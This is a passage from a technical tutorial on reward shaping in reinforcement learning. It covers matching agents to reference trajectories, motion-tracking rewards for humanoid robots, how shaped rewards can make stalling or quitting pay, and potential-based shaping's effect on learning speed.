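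With this reward alone, the best agent averaged 37,233 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,743 for an average human player. The figures for *Pitfall!* were 54,912 and 6,464, and for *Private Eye* 98,213 and 69,571. Without the checkpoints, the same learning algorithm scored nothing in the first two games. It also made no progress in them when the researchers kept the checkpoints but measured similarity by raw pixels, so the checkpoints helped only with a good measure of similarity.

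The threshold is the weak point of any checkpoint rule. The agent gets stuck before a checkpoint it has effectively passed if the threshold is too strict, and collects several checkpoints from one spot if it is too loose.

### Paying for the highest progress so far

Checkpoints that count only once have another advantage. A reviewer of the Atari work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, pointed out that an agent might otherwise stay in the same few states and collect the reward repeatedly. The same idea works for any measure of progress. Let pₜ be the agent's progress at step t, and Mₜ the highest progress so far:

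Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, pₜ)

reward = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁

An agent that steps back and forth beside the start of the grid now earns a total reward of 1 over 200 steps, compared with 100 when every forward move was rewarded. The maximum any behaviour can earn is now 14.

Unlike a rule that rewards advance and penalises retreat, this rule doesn't penalise retreat, which helps when the agent must go back before it can go on. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) presents a benchmark, built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, that rewards movement to the right. It describes agents whose reward was adjusted to remove the penalty for going backwards, but notes that the adjusted reward still gives no information about when or how to do so.

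But the rule makes a false match permanent. If the agent at the crossing briefly matches point 71, its highest progress is 71 for the rest of the episode. It can then walk the entire loop to the key without receiving any reward. A designer who rewards the highest progress should combine it with a window or some other protection against jumps.

The reward also depends on the agent's history. Suppose one agent reaches (0,2) on the grid for the first time, with M = 2. It can still earn 12 in progress rewards. Another agent has walked to (6,1) and back to (0,2), so M = 13 and it can earn only 1 more. Moving north from there gives the first agent a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. A learner that observes only the cell can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns some average of their values.

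The solution is to include M in the agent's state, as Ng, Harada and Russell included the collected flags in theirs. On the grid this gives at most 31 × 15 = 465 combinations of cell and M. The designer can then use M as the potential and add γM′ − M to the reward, with the usual care at the end of an episode, and the optimal policies for the enlarged state are guaranteed not to change. The same applies to the window's m and to the last checkpoint collected.

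In larger tasks, designers often supply this history indirectly. Aytar and colleagues gave the agent its distances to the next two checkpoints. The policy in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) receives the sequence of the agent's past states, so it can infer how much of the demonstration the agent has followed.

### Matching whole trajectories

Other methods match the agent's whole trajectory to the whole reference after the episode ends. Let d(t,j) be the distance between the agent's state at step t and the j-th reference state, with T agent steps and N reference states. The weight μ(t,j) is how much of step t the method assigns to reference state j.

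*Optimal transport* chooses the weights that minimise

Σₜ Σⱼ μ(t,j) d(t,j) − εH(μ)

where every agent step has a total weight of 1/T and every reference state a total weight of 1/N. H is the entropy of the weights, and ε controls how strongly the method favours spreading them out. The reward at step t is −Σⱼ μ(t,j) d(t,j), so a lower matching cost means a higher reward.

*Dynamic time warping* minimises Σₜ Σⱼ μ(t,j) d(t,j) with weights of 0 or 1. It must match the first states with each other and the last states with each other, and in between it can stay or move forwards in either sequence but never go back. The lowest cost up to step t and reference state j follows from a recursion:

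D(t,j) = d(t,j) + min{D(t−1,j), D(t,j−1), D(t−1,j−1)}

*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) gives counterexamples for both optimal transport and dynamic time warping. Optimal transport ignores order, so in a small grid, an agent that visits the subgoals in reverse gets the same reward as one that visits them in the correct order. Dynamic time warping enforces the order but lets any number of agent steps match the same subgoal, so an agent can wait at an intermediate subgoal for most of the episode without penalty.

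TemporalOT is a version of optimal transport that matches each step only to reference states at about the same time. It works if the agent and the demonstrator move at the same pace. Otherwise, a slow agent that spends equal time on each early subgoal and never finishes can receive more reward than one that completes the task.

### Ordered coverage

The alternative that Huey and colleagues propose is ORCA, short for "ordered coverage alignment". It estimates how fully the agent has covered the reference states in the right order. It first turns each distance into a score between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the agent occupies subgoal j at step t:

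P(t,j) = exp(−λ d(t,j))

The coverage of the first j subgoals is then

C(t,j) = max{C(t−1,j), C(t,j−1) × P(t,j)}

At each step, the agent either keeps its coverage of subgoal j or improves it by occupying j after covering the earlier subgoals. For the first subgoal, coverage C is the highest occupancy P so far. The reward at step t is C(t,N−1) × P(t,N), which is high only when the agent has covered all the earlier subgoals and now occupies the last one.

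A small example shows how the three methods differ. The reference visits positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the agent has six steps. The calculation uses ε = 0 and λ = 1 and sums costs or rewards over the episode.

| Agent's positions | Transport cost | Warping cost | Ordered-coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 (finishes and stays) | 0.50 | 0 | 4.42 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 (waits, then finishes) | 0.33 | 0 | 2.52 |
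| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (never finishes) | 0.50 | 1 | 1.89 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 (goes backwards) | 0 | 6 | 0.47 |

Optimal transport gives its best score to the agent that goes backwards, because that agent spends exactly a third of its time at each position. It penalises finishing early as much as never finishing. Time warping gives the same score for finishing early as for finishing on the last step. It penalises the agent that never finishes by only 1, however long the episode, and only on the last step. In an episode of 100 steps with γ = 0.9, discounting shrinks that penalty to about 0.00003. Ordered coverage ranks all four agents in the order a designer would want.

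Huey and colleagues tested the rewards on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with one video demonstration per task. To misalign the demonstrations, they kept the first fifth of each at its original speed and sped up the rest five to ten times. They also used four tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to move its arms to a given position while standing. The Meta-World scores are fractions of the expert's return, and the humanoid scores are average returns. Both count every successful step, so an agent that succeeds earlier scores higher.

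| Reward | Meta-World, misaligned | Meta-World, aligned | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered coverage after pretraining | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |
| Ordered coverage alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| Ordered checkpoints | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |

Ordered coverage clearly leads on the misaligned demonstrations. On the aligned ones, it beats optimal transport only when the agent is pretrained on the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training. The abstract's claim of a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method on the humanoid tasks uses TemporalOT as the comparison. Plain optimal transport did better than TemporalOT on those tasks, and the improvement over it is about threefold. The pretrained agents still scored below 0.05 on three of the ten misaligned Meta-World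 tasks.

The agent needs pretraining because the formula gives partial credit for getting close to a subgoal. In one task, the robot must pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Without pretraining, the agent pushed the bottle directly, because its arm passed close enough to the stick to earn most of the coverage. The Meta-World experiments used λ = 1 and measured distance between image features, so missing a subgoal by 0.1 lowers the reward by only about 10%. Conversely, a subgoal that the robot can never get near lowers the reward for everything after it.

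Ordered coverage also rewards the agent at every step for its current level of coverage. This suits tasks where the agent should reach the final state and stay there until the episode ends, as in these experiments, but not tasks that end at the goal, for the reason given in the previous section. Because the reward depends on the agent's history, the state needs to include some record of it. In Meta-World, Huey and colleagues added only the fraction of the episode that had elapsed, which they describe as an empirical trick.

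### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on how the agent is likely to deviate from the reference. In the table, "repeated states" means the reference passes through the same or a similar-looking state more than once.

| Rule | Changes of speed | Pauses | Detours | Repeated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same time step | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nearest point | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the match can jump | No |
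| Nearest point in a forward window | Yes, up to K points per step | Yes | Yes, if the agent rejoins within the window | Yes, if the visits are more than K points apart |
| Ordered checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes, between checkpoints | Yes, if only one visit is among the next checkpoints |
| Optimal transport | No | No | No | No |
| Dynamic time warping | Yes | Yes, even when the agent should move on | Partly, since each step off the reference adds cost | Yes |
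| Ordered coverage | Yes | Yes, but waiting earns less than finishing | Yes, if the agent returns for the states it missed | Mostly, though near misses earn partial credit |

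## Measuring closeness and weighing it against progress

Once a matching rule has paired the agent's state with a reference state, the designer must turn the distance between them into a reward. On the grid, this distance is a number of cells. A robot's state combines positions, angles and speeds, so the designer must decide which quantities to compare and how large an error in each is acceptable. If the closeness reward is too large relative to the rewards for progress and for reaching the goal, the agent earns the most by staying on the reference and never finishing.

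### What to compare

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) trains a humanoid robot to reproduce recorded human motions such as sprints, cartwheels and dances. Its reward compares the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts with the reference. The velocities help distinguish movements that pass through the same pose, such as raising and lowering an arm.

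If the reward compared raw positions, a robot that drifted half a metre to one side would have a half-metre error on every body part, even if its movement were otherwise perfect. Liao and colleagues therefore choose an anchor, typically the pelvis or torso, and shift the reference horizontally until its anchor lines up with the robot's. They also turn the reference to face the same way as the robot, but keep its recorded height. A designer who also cares where the robot ends up can add a separate reward for the anchor's position.

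It is less clear how many body parts to compare. Liao and colleagues consider tracking all of them inefficient and often unnecessary, since many are close together. *OmniTrack* (2026) compares 14 parts when converting human motions into physically consistent references, and all 31 when training the final policy.

The reward can also use information that the policy never sees. In *HuMiT* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely, the reward compares the robot with the full reference, including body positions, orientations and velocities, but the policy receives only a compact version of that reference. This works because the reward is needed only during training in simulation.

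### From distance to reward

The simplest closeness reward is a penalty equal to the distance, −d. Most motion-tracking systems instead use an exponential:

closeness = exp(−d²/σ²)

The closeness reward equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The scale σ is the distance at which the reward is 0.37. Dividing the distance by σ also removes its units, so the designer can combine errors measured in metres with errors measured in radians.

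A third option is a corridor of width w around the reference, with a penalty of −max(0, d − w). The agent is penalized only when it leaves the corridor.

What the agent learns depends on how much the reward changes when it moves closer. The table gives the slope of each reward, in reward gained per centimetre, for a hand at various distances from its reference position.

| Distance | Plain penalty | Exponential, σ = 0.1 m | Exponential, σ = 0.3 m | Exponential, σ = 1 m | Corridor, w = 0.3 m |
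|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.0100 | 0.0384 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 10 cm | 0.0100 | 0.0736 | 0.0199 | 0.0020 | 0 |
| 30 cm | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0245 | 0.0055 | 0 |
| 60 cm | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.0024 | 0.0084 | 0.0100 |
| 120 cm | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |

The slope of the exponential is steepest at a distance of about 0.7σ. At 3σ it is less than a thousandth of its peak, and the random variation in an agent's returns easily hides a difference that small. With σ = 0.1 m, an agent whose hand starts 60 cm away therefore faces a sparse-reward problem again. Raising σ to 1 m gives it useful guidance at that distance, but almost no extra reward for correcting the last few centimetres.

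The plain penalty guides the agent from any distance, but it can grow without limit. If a fall leaves the hand 2 m from the reference, the penalty for each step equals the total penalty for a 2 cm error over 100 steps. With the exponential, the agent can lose at most 1 per step, which limits the effect of a bad moment.

Liao and colleagues set σ by experiment. *RoboStriker* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to box, lists scaling factors of 0.3 for body position, 0.4 for orientation, 1.0 for linear velocity and 3.14 for angular velocity. A designer can also start with a large σ and reduce it as the agent improves. Zhao, Yang and colleagues do this in *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) to reduce tracking errors when one policy must learn many motions. If σ shrinks faster than the agent's errors do, the signal disappears again.

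### Weighted tracking rewards

Most of these systems descend from *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate clips of human motion, including backflips and spinning kicks. *DeepMimic* acknowledges that its individual components had been known for some time. Its imitation reward is a weighted sum of four exponentials of the form exp(−k × sum of squared errors). The equivalent σ is 1/√k.

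| What the reward compares | k | Equivalent σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint orientations | 2 | 0.71 rad | 0.65 |
| Joint speeds | 0.1 | 3.16 rad/s | 0.10 |
| Positions of hands and feet | 40 | 0.16 m | 0.15 |
| Position of the centre of mass | 10 | 0.32 m | 0.10 |

Because the errors are summed inside the exponential, a large error in one limb can bring a whole term close to zero. If three of the hands and feet are in the right place and the fourth is 30 cm off, the third term falls to exp(−3.6), or 0.03. Liao and colleagues average the squared errors instead, which would give 0.41 in this example with the same σ.

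Peng and colleagues added two training rules that mattered as much as the reward. *Early termination* ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground, so the character earns no reward for the remaining time. *Reference state initialization* starts each episode from a random point in the reference motion, so the character experiences the middle of a backflip before it has learned to jump. They tested each rule by removing it, mostly with a single training run per setting. The scores are average returns, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

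| Skill | Both rules | Without starts from the reference | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, some characters fell over and mimed the motion on the ground. The weights help explain this, because joint orientations and speeds carry 0.75 of the total weight, and a character on its back can still move its joints much as the reference does.

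A character can score well on closeness without learning the motion, as happened with the backflip. When training episodes did not start from states in the reference motion, the character never learned to flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, yet it scored 0.730, compared with 0.791 for a real flip. The flip itself takes up only a small part of the clip, so missing it lowers the score only slightly.

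*BeyondMimic* uses a simpler reward. It adds the four exponentials for position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity with equal weights, for a maximum of 4 per step, then subtracts penalties for exceeding joint limits, jerky actions and self-collisions. The episode ends if the anchor's height or tilt, or the height of a hand or foot, strays too far from the reference.

Liao and colleagues also divide a long reference into one-second pieces and start training episodes more often from the pieces where the robot tends to fail, while still sometimes starting from the easy ones. Three long sequences converged within 8,000 to 10,000 training iterations this way. With uniform sampling, all three still failed after 30,000 iterations, at cartwheels, jumping spins and balancing. A short celebration move took 1,500 iterations instead of 3,000. The method learned 25 references, each several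 minutes long, with one set of training parameters, and the policies completed all of them in a second simulator.

Newer systems have kept this basic form. The reward in *HuMiT* is also a weighted sum of exponential tracking terms, combined with penalties. *MoViC* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO and a tracking reward to train a robot to copy a person filmed by an ordinary camera.

### When stalling or quitting pays

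All these rewards are positive at every step, which would normally encourage an agent to prolong the episode. Motion tracking mostly avoids this problem by comparing the robot with the reference at the same time step, so a robot that stops falls behind and earns less. On the grid, with σ = 2 cells, an agent that never leaves the start collects about 1.3 in closeness reward over a whole episode, while one that keeps up with the reference collects 14 by the time it reaches the goal.

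Peng and colleagues list the fixed timing as a limitation of their method. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) relaxes this constraint by tracking a few keyframes globally and letting the policy adjust the timing between them.

With nearest-point matching, stalling pays. Suppose the agent receives 1 for every step that ends on a reference cell, episodes last at most 200 steps and there is no discounting. An agent that pushes against the edge beside the start collects 200. An agent that follows the reference to the goal collects 14 plus the goal bonus B. Finishing is worth more than stalling only if

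14 + B > 200, so B > 186

Even a much larger bonus B doesn't make the agent reach the goal sooner, because the agent can wait on the reference, enter the goal on step 200 and collect 200 + B.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and no step limit, staying on the reference forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. At (6,1), one step from the goal, entering is worth 1 + B, so B must exceed 99 for entering to be better than staying. Any B above 99 also makes entering immediately better than waiting one step first, which earns 1 + 0.99(1 + B). If the designer keeps a goal reward of 1, the closeness reward must be below 1/99, or about 0.01 per step. Without discounting and with the 200-step limit, it must be below 1/186, or about 0.005.

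Penalties for straying from the reference can make falling into a pit beside the start more rewarding than reaching the goal, just as penalties for remaining distance can. Suppose a robot can never match the reference exactly, and its error incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step. With a goal bonus of 1, the 14-step route to the goal gives a return of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, while falling into the pit on the first step gives −0.1. The bonus would have to exceed 13 × 0.1 = 1.3 for reaching the goal to give the higher return, or 9.9 for an inexperienced robot that needs 100 steps to get there.

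Exponential rewards discourage quitting only while they outweigh the penalties. At an error of 2σ in all four quantities, the *BeyondMimic* tracking reward is 4 × 0.018, or about 0.07 per step. If the penalties for jerky actions and collisions exceed that, a robot tracking this poorly is better off ending the episode. A termination penalty helps, and *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) uses one with a weight of −1. To be reliable, the penalty has to exceed the total future loss that the agent avoids by quitting.

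### Paying for movement along the reference

The stalling problem disappears if the agent is paid for moving along the reference and penalized for straying from it. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, used a reward of this kind to steer simulated robots along a path:

reward = β × (advance along the path) − α × (sideways distance from the path)

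One method turned a list of waypoints into line segments and projected the robot's position onto the nearest segment. The reward depended only on the robot's centre of mass, so the controller had to find a suitable way to move the limbs.

The controller used a neural network, trained on random movements, to predict the results of thousands of random action sequences. It scored each sequence with this reward, carried out the first action of the best one and then planned again. For a four-legged robot, it compared 7,000 sequences, each with 15 steps covering 0.3 seconds. A reward given only at the end of the path would have been far beyond this horizon, whereas the reward for advancing was available at every step.

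The table compares the resulting incentives on the grid, without discounting and with a goal reward of 1. The pit is at (1,0), next to the start. The last column uses β = 1 and α = 0.5.

| Behaviour | +1 per step on the reference | Error penalty of 0.1 per step | Advance minus sideways distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference to the goal | 15 | −0.4 | 15 |
| Stays at the start for 200 steps | 200 | −20 | 0 |
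| Falls into the pit on the first step | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Finishing ranks first only under the last reward. Its weights still matter when the agent has to leave the reference. Agent B from the first section took another of the shortest routes. It was off the reference for 10 of its 14 steps, and its sideways distances add up to 16 cells, so it earns 14β − 16α plus the goal reward. Without the goal reward, the total is positive only if α is below 0.875β. With a higher α, an agent that finds this route before the reference route has little reason to repeat it.

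Model predictive contouring control, an engineering method for machine tools and autonomous racing cars, makes the same trade-off. At each step, the controller plans a short stretch ahead that minimizes roughly q × e² − μ × v, where e is the sideways distance from the path and v is the speed along it. To avoid searching for the nearest point on the path during planning, the controller treats the vehicle's position along the path as another variable. It must also penalize any gap between this variable and the vehicle's real position, because otherwise it could be rewarded for speed by advancing the variable while the vehicle stood still.

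Squaring the distance penalty changes how far the agent strays from the reference trajectory to save time. Suppose straying by e metres saves time worth k × e. With a linear penalty αe, the agent strays as far as it can if k is greater than α, and otherwise not at all. With a squared penalty qe², the best deviation is k/(2q). For k = 1, that is 50 cm with q = 1 and 5 cm with q = 10, so the designer can adjust the deviation gradually through q.

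Humanoid systems sometimes combine time-matched closeness with a progress reward. *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026) gives closeness terms weights between 0.5 and 3, and adds up to 1.5 for moving in the target direction. The progress term is divided by the robot's speed, so it rewards only direction, and the pace has to come from the moving reference.

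### Weighing closeness against the task

Peng and colleagues gave the imitation reward a weight of 0.7 and the task reward 0.3 in all their experiments with additional goals. In one task the character had to hit a target with a spinning kick, and in another with a thrown ball. They also trained policies on each reward alone and tested every policy 100 times.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
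|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a target with a kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Hit a target with a thrown ball | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Imitation alone rarely achieved the goal, because the reference motion contained no information about where the target was. For the kick, adding the reference made success much more likely. For the throw, it lowered the success rate from 93% to 75%, but the character trained only on the task ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. Whether closeness helped the throw depends on the true objective. If the designer just wants the ball to reach the target, imitation hurt performance, but if the designer wants a baseball pitch, the 93% mostly measures something other than pitching.

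The weight on closeness depends mainly on whether the manner of movement is part of the true objective, in which case the reward should always include closeness. If the reference is only there to help the agent find the goal, a lasting reward for closeness can distort the result.

Comparing the weights alone can be misleading. The total reward for advancing along the grid's reference is at most 14β, however long the episode lasts, while a closeness reward of w per step can add up to 200w. With equal weights, closeness can therefore contribute about 14 times as much as progress. It is safer to calculate the total return for finishing, stalling and quitting, as in the table above, and choose weights that give finishing the highest return by a clear margin.

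### When the reference is poor

A permanent closeness reward is most harmful when the reference is inefficient. The following reference takes 18 steps, 4 more than necessary, because the demonstrator turned back west two cells above the goal.

```
y=4   →  →  →  →  →  →  ↓
y=3   ↑  .  .  #  .  .  ↓
y=2   ↑  .  .  #  ↓  ←  ←
y=1   ↑  .  .  #  ↓  .  .
y=0   S  .  .  #  →  →  G
  x=  0  1  2  3  4  5  6
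```

At (6,2), the agent can reach the goal in two steps by going straight down through (6,1), which is one cell off the reference. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 and a penalty of α for each cell of distance, this shortcut is worth 0.99 − α. The reference's six-step detour is worth 0.99⁵, or 0.951. The agent therefore follows the detour whenever α is above 0.039, because the four extra steps reduce the discounted goal reward by only that much.

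A corridor one cell wide would allow this shortcut, but the designer has to know in advance how far the agent might usefully stray. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem without that knowledge. If the potential is −α times the distance, the agent receives a shaping reward of −0.99α for stepping onto (6,1) and α for stepping into the goal one step later, which is 0.99α after discounting. These rewards cancel, so the shortcut remains the best route for any α.

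*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) shapes rewards using a single demonstration that records states but not actions. At each step, the policy receives the next demonstrated state as an additional input, and the potential is minus the agent's distance from that state. Because the potential changes as the demonstration advances, the method includes the time step in the agent's state, so the usual guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies applies. The method also reuses failed attempts by storing copies of past steps, replacing the demonstrated states in them with states the agent reached, and recalculating the shaping reward.

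The tests used empty square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells, a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 500 steps. The poor demonstrations led to a false goal between 2 and 12 cells from the real one. In 30 training runs per setting, the method consistently converged to the best possible return with every demonstration, and did so faster than Q-learning with a plain distance penalty.

Although the plain penalty has no guarantee, it also reached the best return with all the demonstrations once its weight was tuned. When Wang and colleagues tried weights of 1, 20 and 25, only 25 pulled the agent away from the best return. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent is at a false goal 4 cells from the real one with 400 steps left, and the reward continues to compare it with the demonstration's last state. Waiting reduces the return by 400. Walking to the goal reduces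 it by 4 for the steps and c × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) for the growing distance, where c is the weight, so waiting becomes the better choice once c exceeds about 40.

These experiments favour the method because, on an empty grid, the distance to a good demonstration's next state is almost as informative as the distance to the goal. Wang and colleagues leave grids with obstacles to future work. In ablations, much of the improvement came from the potential and the rest from reusing failed attempts. Showing the policy the demonstrated state made no difference on its own. The trained agent also kept to the demonstrated route along the edges of the grid, although many other routes were equally short. The guarantee ensures that shaping doesn't worsen the agent's performance on the task, but the demonstration can still determine which of several equally good policies it learns.

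A retargeted reference may also include movements that the robot can't perform without falling. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* reduces the weight of the main tracking terms when the reference is badly balanced. It measures balance by the horizontal distance between the reference's centre of mass and the point where the ground supports it. When this distance passes a threshold, the weight falls smoothly towards a minimum, so the robot earns less reward for copying a pose that would topple it.

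The designer can also repair the reference before training. In *SPARK* (2026), a robot learning a side flip spent much less time on its initial plateau when the reference was consistent with the robot's dynamics. Adding a closeness term for the joint torques sped up learning further.

### Fading out the closeness reward

Another approach is to reward closeness early in training and gradually reduce the weight of that reward to 0. The agent then gets guidance while it can't yet reach the goal, and later trains on the true task alone. Wang and colleagues list this among the simpler remedies for poor demonstrations, but note that it adds settings that need careful tuning.

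With the 18-step reference, copying the detour remains the best policy until α falls below 0.039. If α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a million training steps, it is below that threshold only for the last 39,000. This gives the agent very little time to discover the shortcut, so training should continue well after α reaches 0.

By then the agent may have stopped exploring. Most algorithms reduce random exploration as training goes on, and an agent that has walked the detour thousands of times rarely tries moving south from (6,2). If the weight falls too early, the agent may not yet reach the goal reliably, and it faces the original sparse-reward problem again.

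Removing a large closeness reward also disrupts what the agent has learned. If closeness earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state on the reference can have a value as high as 100, while the goal reward contributes at most 1. As the closeness reward fades, the value estimates have to fall by up to 99%, and errors left over from the old reward can easily exceed the differences in value due to the goal reward. A smaller closeness reward reduces this problem.

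A potential-based closeness reward does not change which policy is optimal for the original task, so there is less reason to fade it. A designer can still fade it by changing the potential over time. According to a result by Devlin and Kudenko that Wang and colleagues cite, this also preserves the optimal policy, provided that each shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent entered that state.

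For a dance or a baseball pitch, fading out the closeness reward would remove part of the true objective. The character that ran at the target with the ball was trained without an imitation reward, and a policy trained for long enough after the fade may drift towards the same solution.

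## How shaped rewards change the speed of learning

Two shaping rewards can leave the same policy optimal but differ greatly in how long an algorithm takes to find it. In the lava task of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, for example, agents learned much faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line one. The guarantee for potential-based shaping concerns the policy that learning reaches if it runs long enough. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not limit how long this takes, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

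Bahrpeyma finds only partial explanations of when shaping speeds up learning. Most of these explanations, and most of the experiments, date from before 2025 and compare shaping with the algorithms of their time.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The oldest account of how shaping changes learning speed is Wiewiora's 2003 proof that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different Q-values. Suppose a corridor has two states, A and B, with a goal beyond B and a reward of 1 for entering the goal. The agent can move forwards or wait in each state. The designer sets Φ(A) = 0.4, Φ(B) = 0.8 and Φ = 0 at the goal.

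One learner starts with every Q-value at 0 and receives the shaping reward. A second learner gets no shaping reward but starts with its Q-values set to Φ, so both actions start at 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. Both learners use γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.5. They go from A to B, then to the goal, and in the next episode from A to B again. The error is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, and each update adds half of it to the Q-value.

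| Move | Error with shaping | New Q | Error with starting values | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.32 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.56 |
| B to goal | 1 − 0.8 − 0 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A to B | 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.16 = 0.25 | 0.285 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.56 = 0.25 | 0.685 |

The errors match at every step, so the second learner's Q-values exceed the first's by exactly Φ. Since Φ raises the values of both actions in a state equally, the gap between those values is the same for both learners. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by this gap, as they do under the greedy rule, the ε-greedy rule (greedy with occasional random actions) and the softmax rule, which picks higher-valued actions more often.

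For a small table of states, Wiewiora recommends simply setting the initial values to Φ. Because this is equivalent to shaping with Φ, a potential carries the same risks as starting values. If the values are too low, a learner can take exponentially long to reach the goal for the first time.

The equivalence does not carry over directly to neural networks, which have no table of starting values to fill in, and Wiewiora left continuous states as an open question. It also fails for a learner that uses the absolute size of its Q-values, for example to decide when to stop exploring. Müller and Kudenko note that if the potential changes during training, no set of starting values reproduces its effect.

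### Shifting and scaling the potential

In 2025, Müller and Kudenko worked out what starting values do to the first updates. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀. When the learner first tries an action with shaped reward r′, the update moves its estimate towards r′ + γQ₀. The estimate therefore rises only if

r′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

Good moves should pass this threshold and bad moves should not. Even the ideal potential, Φ = V\*, does not guarantee this. On a 25 × 25 grid, it led to fast learning when the initial estimates were 0, but the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. With this potential, even correct moves get a shaped reward of only 0. If Q₀ = 1, every move therefore lowers its estimate, and the learner has to try all of them repeatedly. If Q₀ = −1, even a wrong move can raise its estimate, and the learner keeps repeating whichever move it tried first.

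A designer who can't choose the starting estimates Q₀ can shift the potential Φ instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to Φ in every state that doesn't end the episode raises each shaping reward between those states by b. If the task gives a constant reward r per step, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels the effect of both r and Q₀.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the learner converged within 250,000 steps only with the predicted shift in Φ, for initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When each step gave a reward of −1, the predicted shift worked in some runs and failed completely in others. In that second setting, with initial estimates Q₀ = 0, the shift lowers Φ by 20 everywhere except in final states, where Φ must stay at 0. Any ending, including a timeout, then gives a shaping reward of about 20, and some agents kept returning to where an earlier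 episode had timed out.

They also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets a reward of -1 per step. The predicted shift of 1 gave the best policies, and a shift of 0 was the only other one that solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it balances a pole, shifts of 0 or less did better than no shaping, while positive shifts failed.

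Changing the scale of the potential can't do the same job, because the goal reward limits it. For the goal to look good on the first visit, and for any other ending to look bad, the potential must satisfy

r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

With Q₀ = 0 and a sparse reward of 1, Φ has to stay between 0 and 1. The progress measure on the example grid runs from 0 to 14, which exceeds this limit and makes the last step earn 1 − 13 = −12. Dividing the measure by 14 brings it within the limit. With γ = 0.99, every forward step, including the last, then earns 0.06 to 0.07, every backward step loses 0.07 to 0.08, and standing still never earns anything.

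### The reward horizon

Starting values explain the first updates, but not how long a learner has to wait for useful feedback. Laud and DeJong introduced a measure of this delay, the *reward horizon*, in 2003. In Laud's *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), a task has reward horizon H, roughly, if in every state that some near-optimal policy visits, an action that is nearly the best over the next H steps is also nearly the best overall.

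At (2,0) on the example grid, the foot of the wall, the three rewards require the agent to look ahead by very different amounts:

| Reward | Moves the agent must look ahead | Possible sequences of that length |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 12 | 16,777,216 |
| Straight-line Φ | 7 | 16,384 |
| Shortest-path Φ | 1 | 4 |

With the straight-line potential, seven moves are enough to pass through the gap and reach (4,3). That cell is 3.6 from the goal and (2,0) is 4 away, so going north now looks better than pushing against the wall.

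Laud analysed an algorithm that tries every H-step plan from a state, fixes the best first action and moves on to the next state. Its learning time depends on the number of states a good policy visits rather than the total number of states, and can grow exponentially with H.

To test whether the horizon also matters for ordinary Q-learning, Laud used a 100 × 100 grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves sometimes went in a random direction. He designed potentials that gave accurate feedback only every H steps, with H between 1 and 198, and averaged 100 runs for each. Learning slowed as H increased, except for a small reversal between 100 and 150 that Laud attributes to the edges of the grid. At H = 198, shaping made almost no difference.

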